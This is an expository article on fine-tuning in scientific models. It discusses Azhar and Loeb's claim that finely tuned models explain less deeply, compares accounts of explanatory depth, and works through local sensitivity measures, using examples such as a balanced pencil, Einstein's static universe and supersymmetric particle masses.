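# Fine-tuning of observables and the explanatory depth of models

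## What it means for a model to be finely tuned

Scientists call a model finely tuned when it reproduces an observation only if one of its numbers takes a very exact value. The term is most common in cosmology and particle physics, where it is usually a criticism. Barnes (2021), in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life*, uses it for a theory that needs a "suspiciously precise assumption" to explain observations. Barnes's example is the old Earth-centred model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, Mercury stays within 28 degrees of the Sun and Venus within 47. If all three circle the Earth independently, nothing keeps them together, so the modeller has to add the assumption that they move in step. In a Sun-centred model, both planets appear close to the Sun wherever they are in their orbits, because those orbits are smaller than the Earth's.

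Both models can match the measured angles, but the Earth-centred one does so only with a special setting. Feraz Azhar and Abraham Loeb argued in 2021 that finely tuned models explain less deeply, even if their explanations are correct. Depth is one way in which a correct explanation can be better than another. Philosophers disagree about what depth consists in, and about whether the problem with fine-tuning concerns explanation at all.

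### Parameters, observables and the map between them

A model is a set of equations, or a whole theory, that yields values for measurable quantities, called its observables. Its parameters are the numbers that the model does not determine, so scientists have to measure or assume them. Some are constants in the equations, such as the mass of the electron, and others are initial conditions, such as the point from which a ball starts to roll. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues counted 31 undetermined constants in current fundamental physics, 26 in the standard model of particle physics and 5 in the standard model of cosmology.

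Azhar and Loeb put this into a general form in *Gauging Fine-Tuning* (2018), which preceded their argument about depth. They write the parameters as a list p = (p₁, …, pₙ) and the observables as a list O = (O₁, …, Oₘ). The model is a map from each p to a value O(p). The map may be a line of algebra, or it may involve calculating billions of years of cosmic evolution to get something a telescope can record.

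Each parameter ranges over a finite interval, so the space of possible parameters is an n-dimensional box. Azhar and Loeb admit that the reasons for making it finite are subtle. Most physical theories are effective theories, which physicists expect to hold only within a limited range of energies or sizes. The standard models fail at energies where gravity needs a quantum description, and this upper limit on energy also limits how large masses, and the parameters that determine them, can be. Where a theory sets no such limit, the modeller has to choose one from background knowledge.

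In this setting, an explanation is an argument. Its premises are the parameter values p′ and the map from parameters to the observable, and its conclusion is that the observable has the value O(p′). Philosophers call the conclusion the explanandum (the thing to be explained) and the premises the explanans (the things that explain it). The argument is equally valid whether or not the model is finely tuned, because it uses only the actual values p′.

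A model is finely tuned, for a given observable and parameter, when a small change in the parameter would greatly change the observable. Azhar and Loeb first state the idea more loosely, saying that the phenomenon would not arise if circumstances in the theory had been "a little different". They regard making that phrase precise as the central problem.

### A ball in a bowl and a pencil on its tip

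If a marble is released anywhere inside a bowl, friction eventually brings it to rest at the bottom. The parameter is the release point, the observable is the resting place, and the map from one to the other is constant. One therefore hardly needs to know where the marble started to explain why it is at the bottom.

Now stand a pencil on its point, let go, and suppose that it is still upright five seconds later. The parameter is the initial tilt θ₀. While the tilt is small, it grows as

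θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(2L/3g),

where L is the pencil's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a uniform pencil 15 centimetres long, τ is about a tenth of a second, so the tilt soon multiplies by about 2.7 every tenth of a second. To stay within one degree of vertical for five seconds, the pencil must start within about 10⁻²³ radians of perfect balance. That puts its top out of line by a distance hundreds of millions of times smaller than a proton. Each further second of balance requires a start about twenty thousand times more exact. Lynch (2014), in *The Not-so-simple Pendulum*, worked through the same problem and found that a pencil only an atomic radius off balance tips within a few seconds. The result needs no quantum mechanics.

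We can still explain why the pencil is upright. It started with a tilt below 10⁻²³ radians and obeys the law of motion above, so it is still standing. Each step is correct, but the explanation relies almost entirely on the premise about the initial tilt.

A single model can be finely tuned for one observable and not for another. Almost every initial tilt of a pencil balanced on its tip leaves it lying flat a minute later, but the direction in which it falls depends on tiny details of how it starts. *Cosmology, initial conditions, and the measurement problem* (2010) recounts that Henri Poincaré illustrated this dependence with a cone on its tip, in an essay on the sensitivity to initial conditions now known as chaos.

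### Einstein's static universe

Cosmology once had a pencil on its tip. In 1917 Albert Einstein applied general relativity to the universe as a whole and looked for a solution that stays the same for ever. Matter attracts matter, so Einstein added a term containing a constant λ, the cosmological constant, which acts as a repulsion. Attraction and repulsion cancel when

λ = κρ/2 = 1/R²,

where ρ is the average density of matter, R is the radius of a closed, spherical space, and κ is a constant that expresses the strength of gravity, in units where the speed of light is 1.

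The density in this equation is an average, and in a real universe one would expect it to vary a little. *Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe* (2017), a centennial review, calls it more than a little curious that Einstein did not consider what would happen then. The astronomer Arthur Eddington addressed the question in 1930. *Einstein's cosmic model of 1931 revisited* (O'Raifeartaigh and McCann, 2013) describes the reasoning. A slight drop in density makes the universe expand a little, which thins the matter further and causes more expansion. A slight rise in density sets off a collapse in the same way. For matter without pressure, the mathematics is almost the same as for the pencil. If the radius departs from its balanced value by a small fraction δ, then δ″ = λδ, where δ″ is the acceleration of that fraction. The departure eventually grows by a factor of about 2.7 in each interval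 that light takes to travel the distance R.

Einstein gave up the static solution in 1931. By then Edwin Hubble's measurements suggested that the galaxies were moving apart, but Einstein considered the instability sufficient reason, writing that "on these grounds alone" the old solution no longer seemed to have physical meaning. O'Raifeartaigh and McCann point out that Hubble's data were not yet conclusive evidence for an expanding universe, which makes the instability a more important part of the explanation for Einstein's decision. Eddington also took expanding models more seriously because of the instability.

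The episode is good evidence that physicists will drop a model that works only at one exact setting, but weaker evidence that they drop it because it explains badly. The density of real matter could not stay exactly at the balanced value, so a static universe would not have lasted. That is enough reason to reject it, whatever one's view of explanation.

Later work also showed that a model's sensitivity depends on the kind of change considered. Eddington's proof concerned changes that are the same everywhere in space. *On the Stability of the Einstein Static Universe* reports Edward Harrison's 1967 finding that uneven disturbances in a static universe full of radiation oscillate rather than grow, because pressure resists clumping on scales below the Jeans length. According to *Some Generalities About Generality* (2015), once the pressure exceeds a fifth of the density, the Jeans length is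 larger than the universe itself, so no clump can grow. The matter in Einstein's model has no pressure to prevent this growth. A claim that a model is sensitive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parameter changes and how.

### Neighbouring ideas

*The Multiverse*, a book on the physics and philosophy of many-universe proposals, describes fine-tuning as "just-so-ness", which is different from a failure to fit the data. One second after the Big Bang, the density of the universe had to match a critical value to within about one part in 10¹⁶ for space to be as nearly flat as it is now. The cosmological model of the 1970s could accommodate this match and made correct predictions, but it troubled cosmologists because it did not explain why the match should be so exact.

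Fine-tuning is different from instability, though the pencil and the static universe might suggest they are the same. Stability is a property of a state, which is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, while fine-tuning is a property of the map from parameters to observables. Instability and fine-tuning coincide when the parameter is an initial condition and the observable is whether the system stays where it was. In other cases, a stable system can need fine-tuning. Suppose the bowl is on a table a metre wide, and the observable is whether the marble comes to rest directly above a particular pinhead. The marble's resting state is stable, but the bowl has to be in the right place to within a millimetre or so. Conversely, the pencil starts in an unstable state but needs no tuning to end up flat.

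Robustness is a broader term than insensitivity, which means that an observable keeps nearly the same value when only the parameters change. Biologists call a function robust if it survives damage or mutation, and philosophers of science call a result robust if several different models share it. A marble still ends up at the bottom of a bowl if the bowl has a different shape, which is robustness against a change in the equations.

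In particle physics, naturalness is the requirement that quantities at one energy scale should not depend sensitively on those at a far higher one. Physicists apply it mainly to the mass of the Higgs particle and the size of the cosmological constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry treats it as an absence of fine-tuning "in a rather different sense". For example, a pencil balanced on its tip is finely tuned but does not violate naturalness.

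Outside physics, "fine-tuning" most often refers to the claim that the universe is fine-tuned for life. For example, if the strong nuclear force were more than about 50 per cent stronger, almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. The phenomenon in this case is the existence of life, and the debate soon turns to designers and multiple universes. Critics object that life has no widely accepted definition, which makes it an awkward observable for any map. The argument about explanatory depth applies as much to the pencil as to the cosmos, and does not depend on the outcome of that debate.

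### Which observables count

Any model is finely tuned for some observable if we look closely enough. The marble's resting place is insensitive to where it started, but moving the release point by a fraction of a millimetre changes which point on its surface faces upward when it stops. This sensitivity is not considered a flaw in the model. Azhar and Loeb observe that ordinary objects on Earth also appear finely tuned, since each resulted from a long sequence of accidents, and that their tuning does not seem to require an explanation.

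The philosopher Cory Juhl, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that when a phenomenon depends causally on a large and varied collection of independent facts, we should not be surprised that it is sensitive to many of them. He applies this argument to life and concludes that its sensitivity to the constants of nature needs no exotic explanation.

Azhar and Loeb restrict fine-tuning to "salient" phenomena, those that a model ought to account for, because otherwise every model would count as finely tuned. The map O(p) doesn't determine which observables are salient, so the people who use the model have to choose. Two physicists could therefore agree on every equation and number and still disagree about whether the model is finely tuned in a way that matters. The risk of such disagreement is small for the position of a marble or the curvature of space, because researchers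 already agree on what they want to explain. It is much greater for "our existence", which Azhar and Loeb single out as an especially difficult case.

### The claim about depth

In 2018 Azhar and Loeb broadly endorsed the view that finely tuned theories "cry out for a replacement", and they developed measures to compare how finely tuned different models are. They gave the example of the older big-bang model, which was successfully replaced by cosmic inflation, a proposed burst of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe.

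The 2021 paper offers a reason for wanting the replacement, starting from an objection by William Bialek, a Princeton physicist who, according to Physics Today's *Questions and answers with William Bialek*, has worked to establish biophysics as a subdiscipline of physics. In the textbook *Biophysics: Searching for Principles* (2012), Bialek objected to explanations that depend on the values of parameters. The pencil illustrates the problem. Someone who asks why it is still standing, and hears that it began with a tilt below 10⁻²³ radians, will ask how it came to begin that way, which is at least as hard to answer. With the marble, the question of where it started barely arises.

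Azhar and Loeb developed this dissatisfaction into the thesis that fine-tuning reduces a model's explanatory depth. They supported it by comparing models in two cases, one about the flatness of space and one about inferring a probability distribution from limited data. In both, their analysis favoured the model that intuitively gives the deeper explanation. But agreement with intuition in two cases is modest support, and the thesis also needs an account of depth on which insensitivity counts in an explanation's favour.

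## Why insensitivity might make an explanation deeper

Newton's explanation of the tides seems deeper than the explanation that a car sped up because the driver pressed the pedal, though both are equally correct. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, observed that philosophers had made very few attempts to say what makes one explanation deeper than another. Azhar and Loeb built on Hitchcock and Woodward's answer but arrived at a rather different notion of depth.

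### Depth as a range of invariance

Hitchcock and Woodward write an explanation as an argument in three lines:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Therefore Y = g(x₁, …, xₙ).

The X's are the explanatory variables, Y is the variable to be explained, and the middle line is a generalization that connects them. An argument from a model's parameter values to its observable has the same form.

Hitchcock and Woodward require the generalization to do more than summarize what happened. It must hold under at least one intervention, an idealized manipulation that changes an X and affects Y, if at all, only through that X. The intervention must also change Y, since otherwise it doesn't test the generalization. A generalization that meets this requirement can be used to answer "what if things had been different" questions.

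One of their examples is the height of a plant. Suppose that

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water the plant receives, X₂ the amount of fertilizer, and U stands for unknown sources of error. If an extra amount of water ΔX₁ really would have made the plant taller by about a₁ΔX₁, the formula helps to explain the height. But it explains rather little, because it breaks down so easily. A gardener who withholds most of the water until the last day of the season, and then pours it all on, will not get the height that the formula predicts from the total. A theory of the physiology of growth would presumably still hold in that case, and Hitchcock and Woodward therefore regard its explanations as deeper. On their account, depth increases with the range of invariance, which is the range of changed conditions over which a generalization continues to hold.

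Their other main example is Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², with the height h in metres and the time t in seconds. It explains why a stone takes three seconds to fall 44 metres. The law holds for other modest heights but fails on Mars, or for a drop that is large compared with the Earth's radius. From Newton's laws one can derive, for short falls,

h = (GM/2R²)t²,

where M and R are the mass and radius of the planet and G is the gravitational constant. With the figures for Mars, the same drop takes nearly five seconds. Galileo's law takes the planet for granted, while Newton's treatment makes it a variable. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, because "at the heart of explanation is showing what the explanandum depends on".

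An explanation does not become deeper just by covering more kinds of object. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases gives a statement that applies to more things but adds nothing about what the stone's falling time depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that an explanatory relation should hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, not just at scattered points. This requirement excludes a variant of Galileo's law that they construct by adding terms that vanish only at a few chosen heights, so that the law is right only at those heights.

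### The relation or the outcome

Hitchcock and Woodward require the relation between inputs and outcome to stay the same as the inputs change, whereas Azhar and Loeb require the outcome itself to stay nearly the same.

These two requirements lead to very different assessments of the pencil on its tip. The law that governs its fall holds for every starting tilt, so we can use it to calculate where the pencil would be after five seconds if it had started anywhere else, which counts in the explanation's favour by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard. By Azhar and Loeb's standard the explanation is very shallow, because the pencil would have fallen if its initial tilt had been even slightly larger. The marble in the bowl does well by Azhar and Loeb's standard, but Hitchcock and Woodward would not count moving the release point as a test of the explanation, because the resting place does not change.

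The two accounts can also conflict over extra variables. Hitchcock and Woodward count Newton's treatment of the falling stone as deeper because it includes the planet's mass and radius. Azhar and Loeb note that adding parameters generally lowers depth on their measure. They avoid a direct conflict by leaving for future work cases in which one theory reduces to another in some limit, as Newton's does to Galileo's for short falls near the Earth's surface.

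In *Explanatory Depth in Primordial Cosmology*, a comparison of rival theories of the early universe, Wolf and Thébault (2026) report that Azhar and Loeb consider the two schemes markedly different but plausibly complementary. An example from Hitchcock and Woodward suggests how they might fit together. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of space. One could derive many other facts from this generalization, but cosmologists believe it would have been false if conditions in the very early universe had been slightly different. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that the uniformity, however widespread, is not an explanatory generalization. In Azhar and Loeb's scheme, the uniformity would be an observable, and its sensitivity to the initial conditions would be fine-tuning. An outcome that is finely tuned in one explanation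 may therefore be a fragile premise when it is used to explain something else.

### What counts as a wider range

In the 2012 conference paper *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi asks what it means for a generalization to hold under a "wider range" of interventions. Marcellesi considers three answers and rejects them all.

The first is that a deeper generalization holds under a larger number of interventions. Marcellesi's counterexample is the link between the position of a car's gear stick and the gear the car is in. If the link holds when a driver moves the stick into third with one hand movement, it also holds for infinitely many slightly different movements. Every explanatory generalization therefore holds under infinitely many interventions, so counting them cannot show that one generalization is deeper than another.

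Perhaps an explanation is deeper when the interventions it covers are more important or more varied. Marcellesi tests both ideas on two generalizations that explain why some water in a freezer is frozen. One answers questions that are more varied and at least as important, yet the other seems to explain more deeply because the cause it cites is proportional to the effect. Proportionality, a notion from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, roughly requires a cause to be only as specific as it must be to produce the effect. For example, a temperature below freezing is proportional to the water's being frozen, while a temperature of exactly minus 18 degrees is too specific.

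The objection about counting does not apply to many of Hitchcock and Woodward's comparisons, because one generalization's range strictly contains the other's and nobody has to count anything. The objection matters more when two ranges only partly overlap. It also matters for Azhar and Loeb, since infinitely many tilts keep the pencil upright and infinitely many do not. They avoid the problem by comparing the lengths of ranges, but that requires a choice of scale.

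### Depth as leaving the outcome unchanged

In *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, published eight years before Azhar and Loeb's argument, Imbert (2013) proposed measuring depth by the circumstances that leave the outcome unchanged. Imbert's example is Kepler's second law, which states that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation uses the planet's angular momentum about the Sun, L = r × p, where r is the planet's position relative to the Sun and p is its momentum. Newton's second law implies that

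dL/dt = r × F,

where F is the force on the planet. Gravity pulls along the line to the Sun, so the right-hand side is zero and L is constant. The planet sweeps out area at a rate equal to the size of L divided by twice the planet's mass, so that rate is constant too.

The other explanation is a geometric argument from Newton. The planet travels from A to B in a short interval, with the Sun at S. Without any force, it would cover the same distance again in the next interval and reach a point c. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal areas because their bases, AB and Bc, are equal lengths of the same line and they share the corner S. If the planet is pushed straight towards the Sun at B, it instead reaches a point C, displaced from c parallel to BS. The triangles SBc and SBC share the base SB and have the same height, so their areas are also equal.

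This proof assumes only that the planet's momentum changes along the direction of the force, by any amount. The planet would therefore still sweep out equal areas if gravity were stronger or varied over time, or if forces produced different accelerations from those in Newton's second law.

Woodward's version of depth as invariance does not rank either explanation above the other. The first lets one calculate how the areas would change if a sideways force acted on the planet, which the second does not. The second lets one show that the areas would stay equal even if part of Newton's law were false. Imbert argues that the second is deeper, because the first contains information irrelevant to the fact being explained. Imbert therefore measures depth by the range of circumstances in which an explanation's premises hold and the outcome remains the same. An explanation that is deep in this sense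 answers "would-still" questions, about whether the fact would still hold if something else were different.

Imbert considers this criterion incompatible with Woodward's, because Woodward's notion of invariance favours premises with a lot of physical information and Imbert's favours premises with as little as possible. The kind of explanation scientists should look for depends on their purpose. An engineer who wants to control a car needs to know how it would respond to many different inputs. Someone who hopes to see the green flash, a spot of green light that sometimes appears above the setting Sun, wants to know all the circumstances in which it would still appear. Imbert adds that the criterion cannot be used alone, because the best explanation of any fact would then be the fact itself.

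The weakest assumption about a model's parameters that still yields the outcome is that they lie somewhere in the set of values that produce it. For the marble, the assumption is that it is somewhere in the bowl, and for the pencil, that it is within about 10⁻²³ radians of perfect balance. Azhar and Loeb's thesis about fine-tuning is, in effect, that an explanation is shallower when this set is small.

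Imbert's reason for the criterion, however, does not apply to the upright pencil. The first explanation of Kepler's law is at fault because it contains more than it needs. An explanation of the upright pencil that gives only the upper limit on the tilt contains nothing superfluous. It also cites a proportional cause, since a looser limit would not keep the pencil up. If it is still shallow, irrelevant detail cannot be the reason.

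### Abstraction, precision and stability

Other accounts also connect depth with omitting detail. In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens starts with a true causal model of an event and removes detail from it. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he aims for the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy, and keeps only the factors that made a difference to the event. This procedure would remove the marble's exact release point.

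Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, argues that sciences other than fundamental physics can sometimes explain more deeply than fundamental physics. The reason is abstraction, which Wolf and Thébault summarize as applicability to a greater range of types of physical system. The broader view that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level has gradually become orthodoxy, according to the *Introduction* to a recent volume on levels of explanation.

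An abstract law can still be sensitive to parameters, though. The law for the pencil is quite abstract, since it applies to any uniform rod, of wood or steel, and involves only the rod's length and the strength of gravity. Yet a steel rod of the same length would have to start just as close to perfect balance as the pencil. Weslake's account therefore supports the claim about fine-tuning only indirectly, by making it plausible that an explanation can gain from not depending on certain details.

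The philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski gave insensitivity a more direct role in 2010. They distinguished five dimensions in which one explanation can be better than another: non-sensitivity, precision, factual accuracy, how well the explanation fits other knowledge, and how easily people can grasp and use it. One explanation is strictly less sensitive than another if it is less sensitive to at least one change in background conditions and more sensitive to none. This definition cannot rank many pairs of explanations, because each is more sensitive than the other to some change.

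These dimensions can conflict, and the conflict between non-sensitivity and precision directly affects fine-tuning. It takes a smaller disturbance to upset a precisely described outcome than a roughly described one. For the pencil to be within a tenth of a degree of vertical after five seconds, instead of within one degree, its initial tilt has to be ten times smaller. The explanation of the more precise outcome is therefore more sensitive, even though the pencil is the same. Azhar and Loeb accept that better measurements can make an observable more finely tuned in this way. They reply that their account is mainly useful for comparing two models of the same observable, where the precision is the same for both.

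Roger White's *Explanation as a Guide to Induction* (2005) describes a similar virtue called stability. An explanation is stable if it implies that the outcome could not easily have been different. The marble's resting place has a stable explanation, unlike the pencil's upright position. White uses stability to help decide which explanation to believe, whereas Azhar and Loeb compare the depth of explanations they assume are correct.

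### The argument in steps

With these accounts in view, the thesis that fine-tuning reduces depth can be written as an argument:

1. Two explanations of the same observation can both be correct while one is deeper than the other.
2. Other things being equal, an explanation is deeper in one respect if the observation would have been nearly the same over a wider range of the conditions in its premises.
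3. When a model explains an observation, those conditions are the values of the model's parameters.
4. If the model is finely tuned for an observable, the observable stays nearly the same only over a narrow range of parameter values.
5. Therefore, other things being equal, a finely tuned model explains the observable less deeply in that respect than a model that is not finely tuned.

Hitchcock and Woodward, Weslake, Strevens and Imbert all accept that correct explanations can differ in depth. Cosmology gives a further reason to accept this. Wolf and Thébault note that the Big Bang model without inflation validly explains the flatness of space on virtually any existing account of explanation. If cosmologists are dissatisfied with that explanation, it must be for some reason other than invalidity.

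The third step restates the form of explanation that Azhar and Loeb use, and it fits Hitchcock and Woodward's three-line argument. The fourth step follows almost directly from the definition of fine-tuning, though how narrow a range is depends on what one compares it with.

Imbert most directly supports the claim that insensitivity adds to depth. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski support it as one dimension among several, and so does White, if a virtue that guides belief also makes an explanation deeper. Weslake and Strevens support only the related claim that explanations can improve when they omit detail. Hitchcock and Woodward do not support it, because they require the relation to persist, not the outcome. Some philosophers also doubt that an explanation can work by showing what an outcome does *not* depend on, though Jansson and Saatsi (2019), in *Explanatory abstractions*, report that others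 think certain abstract explanations work this way.

The qualification "in one respect" matters because a finely tuned model might be more precise, more accurate or better connected with the rest of physics than its rival. Azhar and Loeb include a similar qualification in the abstract of their published 2021 paper, where they write that fine-tuning signals a lack of "a particular type of explanatory depth", the type most closely related to insensitivity. They omit it from the title and from the abstract's final sentence, where they write that finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth. The arguments above support only the restricted claim.

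### Survival in other possible circumstances

Wolf and Thébault try to say why insensitivity is valuable. They call an explanation modally robust if the connection between what explains and what is explained would hold in a greater variety of ways the world could have been. An explanation without finely tuned initial conditions is modally robust because the outcome would still follow from many other starting points. They extend the idea to changes in a model's laws and in physics at distant scales.

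This defence of insensitivity comes close to repeating the definition. To say that the marble would reach the same outcome from other starting points is just to say that the outcome is insensitive to them. Calling the explanation modally robust names this property but gives no reason to think it makes the explanation deeper. Wolf and Thébault themselves say that the result holds "by definition".

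The word "connection" is also ambiguous. If the pencil had started with a tilt of one degree, it would have fallen, but the same law would still have connected its tilt to the outcome. So an explanation can be robust in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense and fragile in Azhar and Loeb's, and the appeal to a connection's survival does not show which kind of robustness matters for depth.

Wolf and Thébault's preprint gives no further reasons at this point, but the published version adds some, drawing on Ylikoski and Kuorikoski. Modally robust explanations help us understand why things are one way and not another, and which factors they depend on. They also make an outcome "necessary or at least less contingent", and they remain reliable when conditions vary.

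The appeal to understanding does not clearly favour insensitive models. The pencil's law shows exactly which factor matters and how much, so it explains very well why the pencil is upright and not lying flat. We learn from the marble's law that the starting point hardly matters, which is also worth knowing but isn't obviously deeper.

Reliability is a stronger reason to prefer insensitive models, but it is mainly a reason to trust them, not to consider them deeper. We can check that a marble started inside the bowl, but nobody can measure a tilt of 10⁻²³ radians, so the only evidence that the pencil started so close to balance is that it is still standing. Cosmologists of the 1970s had the same problem, since they inferred the early density of the universe from its present flatness. This makes it harder to know that a finely tuned explanation is correct, but it does not show that the explanation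 is shallow if it *is* correct, which is the case that Azhar and Loeb's thesis concerns.

The claim about contingency is the best candidate for a reason that concerns depth itself. People often ask for an explanation because an outcome seems accidental. The pencil's explanation is unsatisfying because it replaces one apparent accident with another, a complaint that Azhar and Loeb took from Bialek. Anyone who thinks explanations should leave less to accident therefore has a reason to value insensitivity, but that reason doesn't apply for someone who thinks an explanation only has to show what an outcome depends on. The reason also assumes that the parameters could have had other values, which is easy to accept for the tilt of a pencil but much less clear for a constant of nature.

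Wolf and Thébault also argue that explanations that appeal to special initial conditions are unsatisfying partly because they give theorists little guidance in building new models. Inflation, by contrast, gave theorists a physical process to investigate. This practical benefit can justify looking for a replacement even if the existing explanation has no defect as an explanation.

They also decline to define modal robustness precisely. Counting how many other possible circumstances an explanation would survive requires a space of possibilities and a way to measure regions of it, and they think the choice of measure is seriously ambiguous in cosmology. Azhar and Loeb have to make such choices because their thesis requires numbers.

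## Local measures: how strongly an observable responds to a small change

The most direct way to put a number on fine-tuning is to change one parameter slightly and see how much the observable changes. If both changes are percentages, it makes no difference whether a mass is in grams or kilograms. For a parameter p and an observable O, the sensitivity is

(p/O)(dO/dp),

which is the percentage change in O for each one per cent change in p, as long as the changes are small. Mathematicians call this a logarithmic derivative, because it equals d(ln O)/d(ln p). Physicists usually ignore its sign, which shows only whether O rises or falls.

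Suppose O = a − b, with a = 1000 and b = 999. Then O = 1 and dO/da = 1, so the sensitivity to a is 1000. If a rises by one per cent, to 1010, O goes from 1 to 11, an increase of 1000 per cent. The sensitivity is high because two large numbers almost cancel. *Upper bounds on sparticle masses from naturalness* (2015) points out that in longer sums, likewise, the sensitivity to each term is the size of that term divided by the total.

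For a power law, O = p^k, the derivative is kp^(k−1), and multiplying it by p/O leaves k. The power a black body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so the sensitivity of the radiated power to temperature is 4 at any temperature. The place where a marble comes to rest in a bowl has zero sensitivity to where it was released.

### The mass of the Z boson

Particle physicists adopted this measure in the 1980s to judge models with supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a partner. The partners would cancel quantum corrections that otherwise tend to make the Higgs particle, and with it the Z boson (a carrier of the weak force), enormously heavy. But nobody had observed any partners, so they had to be heavy, and the heavier they are, the more precisely the remaining terms have to cancel.

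Ellis, Enqvist, Nanopoulos and colleagues (1986), in *Observables in Low-Energy Superstring Models*, required that observables not depend sensitively on input parameters, and used this requirement to limit the masses in a model derived from string theory. Athron and Miller (2007), in *A New Measure of Fine Tuning*, credit them with the formula for this sensitivity, although it is usually named after Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Francesco Giudice, who popularized it.

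In the simplest supersymmetric model, the mass of the Z boson is approximately given, for some settings of the other parameters, by

M_Z² ≈ −2m² − 2μ²,

where μ is a mass parameter and m² is a parameter of the Higgs field that takes a negative value. The measured M_Z is about 91 GeV, in the energy units that physicists use for particle masses. The sensitivity of M_Z to μ is 2μ²/M_Z², which is about 240 if μ is 1000 GeV. If the sensitivity may not exceed 10, then μ may not exceed about 204 GeV. A limit on sensitivity therefore becomes an upper limit on masses.

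Barbieri and Giudice (1988), in *Upper Bounds on Supersymmetric Particle Masses*, derived such mass limits for all the partners. Some that interact only through the weaker forces had to be lighter than 100 to 200 GeV, while partners that interact through the strong force could exceed 1000 GeV. They presented the limits as "an objective criterion to test (or disprove)" this kind of supersymmetry.

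The limits depend on a threshold, which Barbieri and Giudice set at 10. Grinbaum (2009), in *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?*, attributes this choice to a subjective belief that natural discrepancies between quantities should be smaller than one order of magnitude. The limits also depend on convention. Barbieri and Giudice measured the response of M_Z² rather than M_Z, which doubles every sensitivity, so a threshold of 10 would limit μ to about 144 GeV in the example above.

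As experiments ruled out lower masses for the partners, physicists relaxed the threshold, first to 20 and sometimes to 100. *The Practice of Naturalness* (Borrelli and Castellani 2019) describes how theorists recast some versions of the naturalness problem in terms of fine-tuning after an earlier collider failed to find the partners. If physicists raise the threshold whenever models fail to meet it, they can't use it to rule out much, so the measure is more useful for comparing models than for rejecting them one at a time.

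In a model with several parameters, an observable has a sensitivity to each. Barbieri and Giudice took the largest, while other physicists add the squares of the sensitivities and take the square root. For a − b, the first method gives 1000 and the second about 1414. Athron and Miller object that the measure provides no basis for choosing between them, because each sensitivity is calculated by varying one parameter alone, whereas a cancellation involves several at once.

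### Many parameters and many observables

Azhar and Loeb change all the parameters together. They start from the actual values p′ and take a small step in some direction in the space of parameters. If ε̂ is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, the local fine-tuning of a single observable is

L = (|p′|/|O(p′)|) |ε̂ · ∇O|.

Here ∇O lists the slopes of O with respect to each parameter, and the product ε̂ · ∇O is the slope in the chosen direction. The factor |p′| = √(p₁² + … + pₙ²) is the distance of p′ from the origin. Dividing by |O(p′)| and multiplying by |p′| turns the slope into a fractional change in O per fractional change in the parameters.

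In the a − b example, |p′| is about 1414 and the slopes are 1 and −1. Changing only a gives L ≈ 1414. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount gives L ≈ 1999, the highest value for any direction. Raising both by the same amount gives L = 0.

The sensitivity to a alone was 1000 on the older measure. Azhar and Loeb's value is higher because they compare the step with the length of the whole list (1000, 999), not with a. Adding a large parameter that has no effect on O would therefore also raise L, which is awkward. The length makes sense only if the parameters are pure numbers or share a unit, so Azhar and Loeb rescale them where necessary, as they do for black hole masses in one application.

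For m observables, they combine the separate values as

L = √(L₁² + … + L_m²),

so that sensitivities of 3 and 4 give a total of 5. This treats the observables as if each added something new. If two of them always change in proportion, including both raises L by a factor of about 1.4, although no further adjustment of the parameters is necessary.

Azhar and Loeb then sort the values of L into orders. Order 0 means that L is exactly zero, Order 1 that it is above 0 and at most 1, Order 2 that it is above 1 and at most 2, and so on without limit. They chose whole numbers because, for a power law with one parameter, L is the size of the exponent. For example, the black body's radiation is of Order 4 with respect to temperature. They add that a value very close to zero may not differ significantly from zero. The orders rank models without needing a threshold like Barbieri and Giudice's.

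### Low sensitivity at a delicate setting

A contour of O is a line or surface in parameter space on which O is constant. L is zero along any contour, no matter how finely tuned O is. Azhar and Loeb added a global measure for this reason, and they later based the argument of *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* on that measure.

Always using the steepest direction would avoid the problem, but it is sometimes wrong too. Suppose that a is the weight of a loaded van, b the weight of the same van when empty, and O the weight of the parcel inside. It is no coincidence that the two large weights nearly agree, because both include the van. A heavier van would raise both and leave O unchanged, so a sensitivity of zero is correct here. *Upper bounds on sparticle masses from naturalness* accordingly applies its test only to independent contributions. Whether two parameters are independent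 depends on the physics behind them and cannot be determined from their values at one point.

Even with one parameter, the slope can be misleading. Athron and Miller note that an observable can be stable under infinitesimal changes but unstable under finite ones. A radio is an example. Let the strength of its signal be

S = 1/[1 + ((f − f₀)/w)²],

with the station at f₀ = 100 megahertz and w = 0.1 megahertz. When the dial is exactly on the station, the signal is at its peak and the slope is zero, so L = 0. Yet moving the dial by a tenth of one per cent halves the signal, and moving it by one per cent leaves only about a hundredth of it. The local measure thus gives its lowest value to the very device from which the phrase "fine-tuning" is most familiar.

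While the tilt of a pencil balanced on its tip is small, its tilt after five seconds is proportional to its initial tilt θ₀, so the sensitivity is exactly 1. That places the pencil in Order 1, although it must start within about 10⁻²³ radians of balance. The pencil seems finely tuned because 10⁻²³ radians is minute compared with the range of tilts it could have had, but the sensitivity is a slope at one point and doesn't depend on that range.

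Athron and Miller would not count this as tuning. They argue that an observable proportional to a parameter should not seem tuned just because the parameter is small compared with some supposed maximum, since nothing cancels. Their view suits particle physics, where the worry is large terms that cancel, but it leaves out the feature of the pencil that makes its explanation unsatisfying.

### The mass of the proton

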